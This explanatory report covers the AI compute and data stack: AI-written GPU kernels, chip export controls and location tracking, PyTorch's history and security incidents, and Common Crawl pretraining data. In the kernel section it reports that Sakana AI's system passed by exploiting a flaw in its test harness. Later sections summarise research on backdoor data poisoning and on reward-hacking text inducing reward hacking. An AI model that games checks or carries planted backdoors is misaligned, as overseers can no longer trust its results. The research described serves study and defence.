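Leaving CUDA is also getting easier. Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers describe what should happen to a tile of numbers. Its compiler decides how to divide the work among the chip's arithmetic units and when to fetch data. OpenAI reported that a Triton kernel of under 25 lines could match cuBLAS at multiplying matrices. Triton now supports AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so one kernel can run on both, though programmers often have to adjust the tile sizes to make it fast. Hooker had recommended specialised languages like this, along with software that tunes itself to each chip, to make unusual ideas easier to try.

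AI models can now do part of the remaining work. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gave models 250 pieces of neural network code and asked for faster kernels. The best models of early 2025 produced a kernel that was correct and at least as fast as PyTorch's own in less than 20 percent of cases. By the end of that year, Meta reported in *KernelEvolve* that its system had produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks. The system had also written 160 standard PyTorch operations for three kinds of chip, from Nvidia, AMD and Meta, and all of them passed their tests. Meta said that this cut the work from weeks to hours. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the *KernelBench* figure counts only kernels that were also fast enough. But Meta's result is directly relevant to switching costs, since its own chip started with much less software than Nvidia's.

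AI-written kernels also help companies that already work without CUDA. In May 2025, Google DeepMind said that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important kernel used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. The overall gain was smaller because one kernel is a small part of a run.

These systems need careful checking. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were false. Sakana's system had exploited a flaw in the testing program that let it avoid the check for correct answers. Kernels still suit automation, because anyone can compare a kernel's output with that of a slow, simple version. It is much harder to check that thousands of new chips will work together for three months. Automation will therefore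 probably reduce the cost of rewriting code before it reduces the cost of testing a full run.

### Export controls and smuggling

Governments can use the concentration of chip supply to influence who trains powerful models. Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive physical goods designed mostly by a few American companies. Since 2022, the United States has restricted their sale to China. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed within the limits. Epoch AI estimates that the first two, the A800 and H800, made up about a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until the government banned them in October 2023. The next, the H20, made up about 13 percent until April 2025. The controls affected what Nvidia sold, but for much of this time they slowed Chinese buyers without cutting them off.

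Some of the better chips reached China anyway. Nvidia long denied this, but on 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

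The scale of the smuggling is uncertain. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At roughly $35,000 per GPU, $2.5 billion worth of H100 servers would contain about 71,000 GPUs. That is a tiny share of Nvidia's total sales, but DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model. Export controls can therefore limit a country's total computing power without stopping a particular training run.

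A company can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. The US Commerce Department restricted this in November 2026. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centres now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points used in earlier export rules, the limit is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 points each.

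### Checking where chips are

One remedy for smuggling is to have chips prove where they are. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a message within t milliseconds can't be more than 100t kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could answer for it. Real networks are slower, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China.

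Nvidia already has a tool for locating its chips, called Fleet Intelligence. It uses server data and communication delays, as described in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no starting date. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, or about 1.5 percent of the seven million that Huang said Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. A chip that has never run the software can't report its position. If a registered chip stops responding, inspectors learn that something may be wrong but not where the chip went.

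Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. Another of the bills would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. None of the three was law at that point.

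The Chip Security Act's effect would depend on how chips are tracked. The draft allows inspections, statements by the companies themselves or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company smuggling chips would presumably sign a false statement, so that option adds little. In March 2026, the industry group that represents Nvidia called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's own representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing.

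That disagreement illustrates the weakness of governing AI through one supplier. Nvidia knows more than the government about what its chips can do and who buys them, but it earns money from sales that stricter rules would prevent. Its knowledge is also incomplete. Huang told senators that the company sells to computer makers and can't control where its chips go afterwards, and that it was learning about some of Megaspeed's affiliates from the press. Still, few governments could quickly build comparable influence over Nvidia's customers. During a shortage, Nvidia can demand a neocloud's customer list before supplying any chips, and Faisal reports that it now does.

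If more companies leave CUDA, this kind of control will become harder in some places and easier in others. TPUs in Google's own data centres are difficult to smuggle, but Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so a government could still restrict the chips at the factory, or restrict the machines that make them, as the third bill would. Huawei's chips are the clearest exception, because American rules can hinder their manufacture but can't control who receives them. The controls give Chinese laboratories a reason to move to Huawei despite the cost, and cheaper software ports would make that move easier.

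## Deep learning frameworks from Theano to PyTorch and JAX

Most people who build neural networks write Python and never write CUDA code. A framework turns their Python into calls to the kernels that Nvidia and other chipmakers supply. CUDA has remained in use since 2007, while researchers have changed frameworks several times. The largest of these moves was from TensorFlow, which Google had built and promoted, to PyTorch.

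### What a framework does

A framework passes a network's arithmetic to the chip and also computes gradients. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight increases. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

A network with only two weights is enough to show the method. Take an input x = 2 and weights w<sub>1</sub> = 3 and w<sub>2</sub> = 0.5. The network first computes h = w<sub>1</sub>x = 6, and then its prediction, p = w<sub>2</sub>h = 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4. The framework now works backwards from the error:

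- The error changes with p at a rate of 2(p − 5) = −4.
- p changes with w<sub>2</sub> at a rate of h = 6, so the gradient of w<sub>2</sub> is −4 × 6 = −24.
- p changes with h at a rate of w<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, so the error changes with h at a rate of −4 × 0.5 = −2.
- h changes with w<sub>1</sub> at a rate of x = 2, so the gradient of w<sub>1</sub> is −2 × 2 = −4.

Both gradients are negative, so increasing either weight reduces the error. If the step is 0.01 times the gradient, w<sub>2</sub> rises to 0.74 and w<sub>1</sub> to 3.04. The prediction becomes about 4.50, and the error falls from 4 to about 0.25.

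Going backwards saves work because both gradients use the same −4. In a model with billions of weights, one backward pass gives every gradient, whereas changing each weight slightly and rerunning the model would take billions of runs. Researchers used to derive gradient formulas by hand and had to redo them whenever they changed the network.

### Fixed graphs and line-by-line execution

To work backwards, the framework needs a record of the steps, called a computation graph. In Theano and the first version of TensorFlow, the programmer's code only built this graph, which the framework then optimised and ran repeatedly on the data. Printing h showed a description of a multiplication, not the number 6. To get the number, the programmer had to run that part of the graph separately.

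PyTorch runs each line immediately, a style called eager execution. It records the operations as they happen, making a new record on each run. *Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning* (2020) compares this style with fixed graphs by adding two numbers, and notes that PyTorch variables hold actual values. Ordinary debugging tools and Python loops therefore work. A fixed graph needs special operations for a loop whose length varies, such as one over the words of a sentence.

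A fixed graph has advantages too. The framework has the whole computation before running it, so it can merge steps and plan memory use. It can also run the finished graph without Python, which is useful on a phone.

Eager execution used to be slow. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) explain in *PyTorch* how they avoided most of the delay. They wrote most of the framework in C++, which is faster than Python. They also had Python add each kernel to the GPU's queue and move on to the next line while the GPU was still calculating. They were willing to give up 10 percent of speed, but not 100 percent, to make the framework much simpler.

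### From Theano to JAX

Yoshua Bengio's University of Montreal group, later called Mila, developed Theano, which was for years the main framework for deep learning. Caffe, from Berkeley, was popular for image recognition, but users described their networks in configuration files, which made unusual designs awkward. Torch was more flexible but used Lua, a language few scientists knew.

Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. It used fixed graphs, as Theano did, but Google could pay a large team to maintain it. In September 2017, after almost ten years of development, Mila announced that it would stop work on Theano after version 1.0, which came out that November (Bocco, *Announcing Theano 1.0.0*, 2017). *RIP Theano* (Synced, 2017) attributes the decision mainly to Theano's lack of the continuous support that Google and Microsoft gave their own frameworks. Bengio said that maintaining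 Theano was no longer the best way for the group to help new research ideas.

Facebook, now Meta, began PyTorch in 2016 and released it in early 2017. It combined parts of Torch with Python and the eager style of Chainer, a Japanese framework. In 2018 Google researchers released JAX, which transforms a Python function into another function, such as one that computes its gradient or handles many inputs at once. JAX can also compile the function into a graph for XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs and other chips. Compiling gains speed but brings back some of the inconvenience of fixed graphs. For example, a print command inside a compiled function normally runs only while JAX is compiling it.

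### How TensorFlow lost its research majority

The best count with a traceable source comes from *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, which Horace He published in The Gradient. He searched papers from major conferences for the names of the two leading frameworks. The last two columns are calculated from his counts.

| Conference | PyTorch papers, 2018 | TensorFlow papers, 2018 | PyTorch papers, 2019 | TensorFlow papers, 2019 | PyTorch share, 2018 | PyTorch share, 2019 |
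|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (vision) | 82 | 116 | 280 | 125 | 41% | 69% |
| NAACL (language) | 12 | 34 | 66 | 21 | 26% | 76% |
| ACL (language) | 26 | 34 | 103 | 33 | 43% | 76% |
| ICLR (general) | 24 | 54 | 70 | 53 | 31% | 57% |
| ICML (general) | 23 | 40 | 69 | 53 | 37% | 57% |
| Total | 167 | 278 | 588 | 285 | 38% | 67% |

TensorFlow's total hardly changed, while PyTorch's more than tripled. The totals could be the same whether newcomers chose PyTorch and existing users kept the framework they had, or many users left TensorFlow and others replaced them.

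The count also has biases. Horace He left out papers that named both frameworks and papers with authors from Google or Facebook, and he had interned on the PyTorch team that summer. Gradient Flow's *One simple graphic researchers love PyTorch and TensorFlow* searched a much larger set, all the papers on a popular preprint server. It found about 1,800 papers from the first half of 2019 that mentioned TensorFlow. A similar number mentioned PyTorch, up 194 percent in a year. PyTorch's lead that year depends on which papers one counts, but both searches found PyTorch growing very quickly.

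Later figures are harder to check. PyTorch's *2024 year in review* (2024) puts its share of AI research implementations at over 70 percent. Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code and tracked the frameworks they used, could have continued the series, but Meta closed it in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Trending papers, with their scores*. Paper counts also give a student's experiment the same weight as a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and they miss companies that don't publish.

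Google responded to PyTorch in late 2018 by announcing that TensorFlow 2 would run line by line by default, with an option to turn a function into a graph. PyTorch already ran line by line, and its developers added a way to produce graphs with a tool called TorchScript. One of its methods was to run the program on an example input and record the operations. If the program had two branches, the recording contained only the one that the example had taken. In 2023 the developers introduced torch.compile, which captures graphs while the program runs and goes back to ordinary Python for code it can't handle. On GPUs, it usually turns the graphs into Triton kernels.

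By the time TensorFlow 2 came out in September 2019, its main technical disadvantage was much smaller, but researchers did not return. The Gradient had predicted this, because most researchers' collaborators already used PyTorch and the code they wanted to build on was written in it. The same network effects had not protected TensorFlow a year earlier, because researchers can choose a framework again with each new project, whereas each user in Arthur's model makes one permanent choice. Researchers who switched could also still use old TensorFlow results, since anyone could write the same network in PyTorch and compare its accuracy with the published figure.

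The move was easier because other layers hadn't changed. Both frameworks used Python, so researchers kept most of their skills. Both also relied on the same Nvidia libraries for most of the heavy computation, which is probably why TensorFlow never gained a large speed advantage. Google also made it harder to stay with TensorFlow by repeatedly changing how programmers were supposed to write code for it.

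Companies had more to lose than researchers by switching, because their products already ran on TensorFlow and they needed its tools for servers and phones. TensorFlow still appeared in slightly more new job advertisements than PyTorch from 2018 to 2019, by 1,541 to 1,437. So how quickly researchers switched is a poor guide to how quickly a company can replace a framework in a product that people already use.

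### What the leading laboratories use

OpenAI made PyTorch its standard framework in January 2020 and said the switch had cut the time to try an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days (OpenAI, 2020). It could still use other frameworks for specific technical reasons. Meta built PyTorch and still uses it. *The Building Blocks of Agentic AI* (Meta, 2025) presents new tools for clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

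Google developed TensorFlow but no longer trains its main models in it. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists JAX and Pathways, Google's system for coordinating many chips, and so does Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), for a model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Anthropic, the evidence comes from job advertisements. One lists maintaining core parts of frameworks "in JAX, PyTorch, etc." as part of an engineering job, but doesn't specify which framework Anthropic uses to train Claude.

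The leading laboratories don't all depend on PyTorch, but most potential buyers of non-Nvidia chips do, and this has become a problem for the companies that sell those chips. PyTorch's developers wrote many of its features for Nvidia GPUs, which were already the standard research hardware in 2016. In 2020 Google released PyTorch/XLA, which collected operations and compiled them together before running them on a TPU. Users had to mark which parts of their code to compile and wait for them to compile, and they couldn't run the code line by line.

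Google started again in mid-2025, this time with Meta's help, and released the result, TorchTPU, as open-source software on 20 October 2026. Simpson (2026) reports in *Introducing TorchTPU* that the team tested it on the 5,000 most downloaded models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that some of Google's largest cloud customers use it in production. In the simplest case, a program should run on TPUs once a programmer changes "cuda" to "tpu", though it may not run fast. For example, many models divide their attention calculation into pieces 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs work best with 128 or 256 (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *TorchTPU*). A laboratory can choose a different width for its next model, but a trained model's width is built into its weights.

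The day before, Amazon had opened a test version of TorchNeuron, its own equivalent for Trainium chips, to all developers, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*. Amazon is also contributing code to make PyTorch's features less dependent on Nvidia's chips, according to Сизов (2026) in *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia*.

Google created both TensorFlow and JAX, so its decision to support PyTorch is good evidence that many customers won't rewrite their code to get cheaper chips. PyTorch therefore looks harder to replace than TensorFlow was in 2018. But Google's support could also weaken Nvidia's hold, because it makes PyTorch programs easier to move to other hardware. No chipmaker owns PyTorch, which Meta handed over to the non-profit Linux Foundation in 2022.

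### Which networks are easy to build and inspect

Frameworks also influence which designs researchers can test fairly. The Gradient cites a finding that existing GPU versions of capsule networks ran about 100 times slower than they could have. Hooker uses capsule networks as an example of an idea poorly suited to the available chips, but the finding means the software was also partly at fault. Frameworks relied on ready-made kernels for common operations, and nobody had written good ones for capsules.

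PyTorch has been useful to safety researchers who study existing networks because it lets them attach a function, called a hook, to any component of a model. The hook runs when the component finishes and can read or replace its activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents the country in "The capital of Peru is". They run the model on the same sentence about Chile, save the activations from one block, and substitute them while the model processes the sentence about Peru. If the answer changes from "Lima" to "Santiago", those activations carry information about the country.

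Two widely used tools make such experiments easier. TransformerLens began as a set of well-known models rebuilt in its own code, so someone had to add each new design by hand. Its models have a consistently named hook at every important step. nnsight works with the original PyTorch models, so it covers more of them, but researchers have to deal with the different names that developers give their components. Neither tool works directly on JAX models, for which Google DeepMind has released a separate toolkit called Penzai.

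A large laboratory could probably rewrite tools like these with fairly little effort, because saving and replacing activations involves the same mathematics in any framework. Students and small groups who rely on free tools would lose more. Rewriting the tools would not settle the harder question of whether a finding about one network also applies to a different kind of network.

Even in PyTorch, making a model faster can make it harder to inspect. A compiler may merge several steps into one kernel and never store the intermediate values, so a hook can't read them. Researchers can turn compilation off for an experiment, but a company serving millions of users can't easily give up the speed. To monitor activations in a running product, it has to build the monitoring into the serving software.

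### Security of a shared framework

When so many laboratories install the same software, an attacker who compromises it can reach them all. This happened on a small scale in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly test version then required a package called torchtriton, which contained the Triton language and which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* explains that someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Python's installer gave PyPI priority, so it fetched the malicious copy.

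The program collected usernames and network addresses, and could read files in the user's home folder, including keys to other machines. It sent the data out disguised as requests to look up website addresses, according to Bitdefender's *PyTorch identifies malicious dependency in its nightly build*. This could have exposed an AI company engineer's keys to servers holding unreleased models. The package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), but victims could not check.

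PyTorch (2022) told anyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December to remove it at once. The stable version was not affected. The same method would have done far more damage there, because most people use the stable version.

Model files were a longer-lasting weakness. PyTorch traditionally saved models in a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands as well as numbers, so opening a stranger's model could run the stranger's program. Hugging Face developed an alternative, safetensors, that stores only the numbers and a description of them. In January 2025 PyTorch's developers made it refuse most commands by default when loading files. This protected users as they upgraded, which would have been much harder if every laboratory had its own framework. Three months later, researchers disclosed that attackers could bypass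 the same protection in earlier versions, where careful users had been switching it on by hand.

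## Common Crawl and the shared web text used for pretraining

Developers can't easily remove a web page's influence from a model that has already learned from it, whereas they can fix PyTorch with an upgrade. Many of the pages used for pretraining come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the public web and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, years before today's large language models. Its archive goes back to 2008 and now holds more than 10 petabytes of data. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and its October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages.

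### How a web page becomes training text

Common Crawl's program, CCBot, collects pages from websites that allow it and saves each page's full code, including menus and adverts. Common Crawl also publishes a version with only the text. Its *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists the full pages at 79.5 tebibytes when compressed and the text versions at 6. Many developers still start from the full pages and extract the text themselves, because this gives them more control over what to leave out.

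Most of the text that developers extract from Common Crawl never reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model, gives figures for each step. The model's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls between 2013 and 2024. The shares for duplicates and for the remaining documents are calculated from the developers' counts.

| Step | Share of the original documents |
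|---|---|
| Removed: blocked web addresses | 0.9% |
| Removed: too short or too long | 40.4% |
| Removed: too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Removed: too much repetition within the page | 12.5% |
| Removed: nothing left without menus and stock phrases | 2.8% |
| Removed: not in English | 2.4% |
| Removed: too many suspicious sentences | 3.7% |
| Removed: exact copies of other documents | 10.3% |
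| Removed: near copies | 1.2% |
| Left in the pool | 3.8% |
| Used in the final training mix | 1.2% |

The English filter removed little because earlier rules had thrown out most pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that checked the language early, and only 48 percent of documents were left after that step. So the percentage a filter removes depends partly on the order of the steps.

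*CCNet* (2019), which describes an early cleaning system, reported little overlap between consecutive monthly crawls. But copies accumulate over many years, and two thirds of the documents that passed Olmo's first filters were exact copies of others.

Near copies, such as the Lima article reposted on another site under a different header, are harder to find because the texts don't match exactly. Olmo's developers broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined, so 90 shared runs out of 100 gives 0.9.

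Comparing nearly 13 billion documents pair by pair would take far too long. The program instead takes 286 samples from each document, in 26 groups of 11. It chooses them so that any one sample matches between two documents with probability s. It examines a pair only if all 11 samples in at least one group match, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s<sup>11</sup>)<sup>26</sup>.

That is about 90 percent when s is 0.8, but only 1.3 percent when s is 0.5. The program then measures the similarity of the selected pairs and keeps the most recent copy.

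A small classifier next scores each page for quality. Olmo's developers trained it to distinguish examples of good answers and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so a high score means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. Within each topic, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

In the last step, mixing, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures of sources and topics, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on their tests. This greatly increased the share of science and software pages. In the final 5.9 trillion tokens, Common Crawl pages made up 76.1 percent, academic PDFs 13.6 percent and code 6.9 percent. Another 2.6 percent was mathematical pages that other developers had taken from Common Crawl.

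### From GPT-3 to Nemotron-CC

Common Crawl's share of a model's training data depends partly on how the developer mixes its sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports that filtered Common Crawl text supplied 410 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available, or 82 percent. But OpenAI drew more heavily, relative to their size, on smaller sources that it considered better, so Common Crawl made up only 60 percent of what GPT-3 was trained on. Training covered less than half of the Common Crawl text, but went through Wikipedia about three times.

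OpenAI kept that dataset private. Other groups published theirs, and later developers have mostly built on these:

| Corpus | Year | Made by | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | Google | One monthly crawl, cleaned with simple rules |
| The Pile | 2020 | EleutherAI | 22 sources, with Common Crawl only about 18 percent |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute | Web pages only, with heavy removal of duplicates |
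| FineWeb | 2024 | Hugging Face | About 15 trillion tokens, with duplicates removed within each crawl |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | A group led by university researchers | A classifier trained on good answers selects the pages |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | Nvidia | Pages sorted by quality, plus text that AI models rewrote |

The Pile argued that a model needed books, papers and code as well as web pages. RefinedWeb found that web text alone could do better than such collections if cleaned well enough. Common Crawl thus became more important as filtering improved.

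The same Common Crawl archive can produce very different training sets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that C4's developers kept only lines that ended in punctuation and dropped any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Such a word list can also remove advice on sexual health. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes a much stricter process that kept 1.48 percent of the original data. WanJuan-CC's developers removed 90.2 percent of their text as duplicates, while RefinedWeb's removed about half.

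Experts disagree about how much repetition is harmful. FineWeb's developers found that removing duplicates across all crawls at once was hardly better than not removing them, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). Olmo's developers removed duplicates across all crawls, then deliberately repeated the best pages.

AI models now help choose the pages used for training. To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller selection of educational pages, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade 450,000 documents and used the grades to decide which other pages to keep. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the LLM-jp-4 developers repeated the grading with a different model because they worried that Llama's licence would restrict their own. Anyone who uses the original FineWeb-Edu inherits Llama's grading of what is educational, including any mistakes. Common Crawl's archive has stayed in place since 2008,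 but the text that developers take from it has changed a great deal.

### How many models depend on it

In the best-known count, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation found that at least 30 of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023, or 64 percent, had used filtered Common Crawl text. Common Crawl still gives that figure on its website, but nobody can repeat the count for the leading models of 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training sets for several of their largest models.

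Developers who publish their data still rely heavily on Common Crawl. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a model whose general web text comes mainly from Common Crawl, including 4.28 trillion tokens that Nvidia had cleaned for Nemotron-CC. In *Motif 3* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, which contain more than web pages, make up about 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion training tokens. Nvidia therefore has influence in this layer as well as in chips, though its position here is weaker because anyone can download Common Crawl and filter it differently.

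Developers also train on material other than general web text. Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens, including science, mathematics and code (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

A company with enough money can run its own crawler, and the largest ones do, but it can't go back to 2013 and collect pages that have since disappeared. Smaller developers have even more reason to use a shared crawl. Olmo's developers spent only about $11,300 on computing for the first round of filtering because someone else had already collected the pages.

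### Blocking, licences and AI-written pages

Many publishers want their articles out of Common Crawl's archive. Its crawler, CCBot, is now one of those that news sites block most often, as Tobitt reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). Common Crawl's public opt-out list includes the BBC, The Guardian and The Washington Post, and one entry covers more than 900 news sites. In June 2026, a trade body for American publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete the ones it had.

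The dispute is partly about whether opting out works. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that the archive contained millions of paywalled articles, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies able to train on them (summarised in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*). Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading publishers and said the organisation had always acted in good faith, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

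Blocking affects the best material most. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, new instructions to crawlers had put at least 5 percent of C4's text off limits. For C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28 percent. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) also cites research showing that publishers are more likely to withhold content that is more valuable.

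This trend will probably continue. Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers that they haven't approved, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). In October 2026, large AI companies promised to obey a single standard instruction so that publishers won't have to block each crawler separately, according to *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (CNA, 2026).

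Some publishers sell access instead. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its articles. Such deals favour companies that can afford them. They also make training sets less alike, since a licensed article reaches only the developer that paid for it.

Meanwhile, AI models are writing a growing share of what remains. Stanford's index cites an estimate by Graphite, a marketing firm, that they produced 51.7 percent of new online articles by early 2025. This figure depends on software that estimates whether a person wrote a text. Graphite also sampled from Common Crawl, so it probably missed sites that block CCBot, including many newspapers with human writers. The true share of AI-written articles could well be lower.

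Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text, meaning text generated by models, can fully replace real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text. Training on synthetic text alone has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks. A lot of synthetic text is also made from web pages, as in Nemotron-CC, where models rewrote Common Crawl documents, so developers who use it need fewer new pages but still depend on existing ones.

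### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers already filter their pretraining data, so they can also remove material that would help someone build a weapon. The usual alternative is to train the finished model to refuse requests for such help, but anyone with an open model's weights can often undo the refusals with a few hundred steps of further training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge is harder to restore when a model never had it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, mostly on pages from DCLM. For some models, they first removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. These made up 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on harmless biology questions for which correct answers indicate related dangerous knowledge.

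The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. The researchers then trained these models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training.

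A more selective version used a second classifier to keep harmless documents from being removed. It needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and ran in a day and a half on 80 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Olmo's developers assume, the run would cost less than $6,000.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when attackers both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.

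Filtering also seems to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

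These models are small, and other results are less encouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a test in which one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also notes that larger models might infer the missing knowledge from harmless text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. For example, it is easier to find every page about virology than every page that might teach a model to deceive.

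Any developer can apply such a filter on its own, so the shared archive doesn't prevent this safeguard. Nvidia or Hugging Face could protect many more models by filtering the corpora they publish, but those models would then be less useful to biologists. People who had already downloaded the unfiltered versions would also still have them.

### Poisoned pages

Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try to get harmful text into a training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training set, which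 would make larger models safer.

250 documents would be about one in every 39 million of Olmo's filtered web pages. The fault tested in this study only made the models produce nonsense, and the result may not hold for more complicated behaviour or much larger models. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training text, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the filters. But the filters for the open corpora are public, and one successful attack could affect every developer who uses the same corpus.

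### What models learn from text about AI

Common Crawl also contains stories, forum posts and research papers about AI systems that deceive or attack people. Some researchers worry that a model might learn from these texts how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. They then gave the models situations in which an AI could act well or badly.

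The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Adding many synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well reduced this to 9 percent, while adding documents about misbehaviour increased it. Post-training weakened these effects without removing them.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, such as by changing a test instead of fixing the program. Training on documents that discussed this behaviour made some models more likely to cheat, even though the documents didn't demonstrate it. Ordinary post-training removed the most serious cases.

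Both experiments used far more concentrated text than a normal crawl contains, so they probably exaggerate the effect of a few science-fiction stories. Choosing a bad answer from written options also differs from acting badly unprompted. Still, a drop from 45 to 9 percent is large enough that adding good examples is worth trying, especially since it takes few resources. Deleting everything about AI misbehaviour would be riskier, because a model that helps with safety research needs to know about it.

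### Whether shared data makes models fail alike

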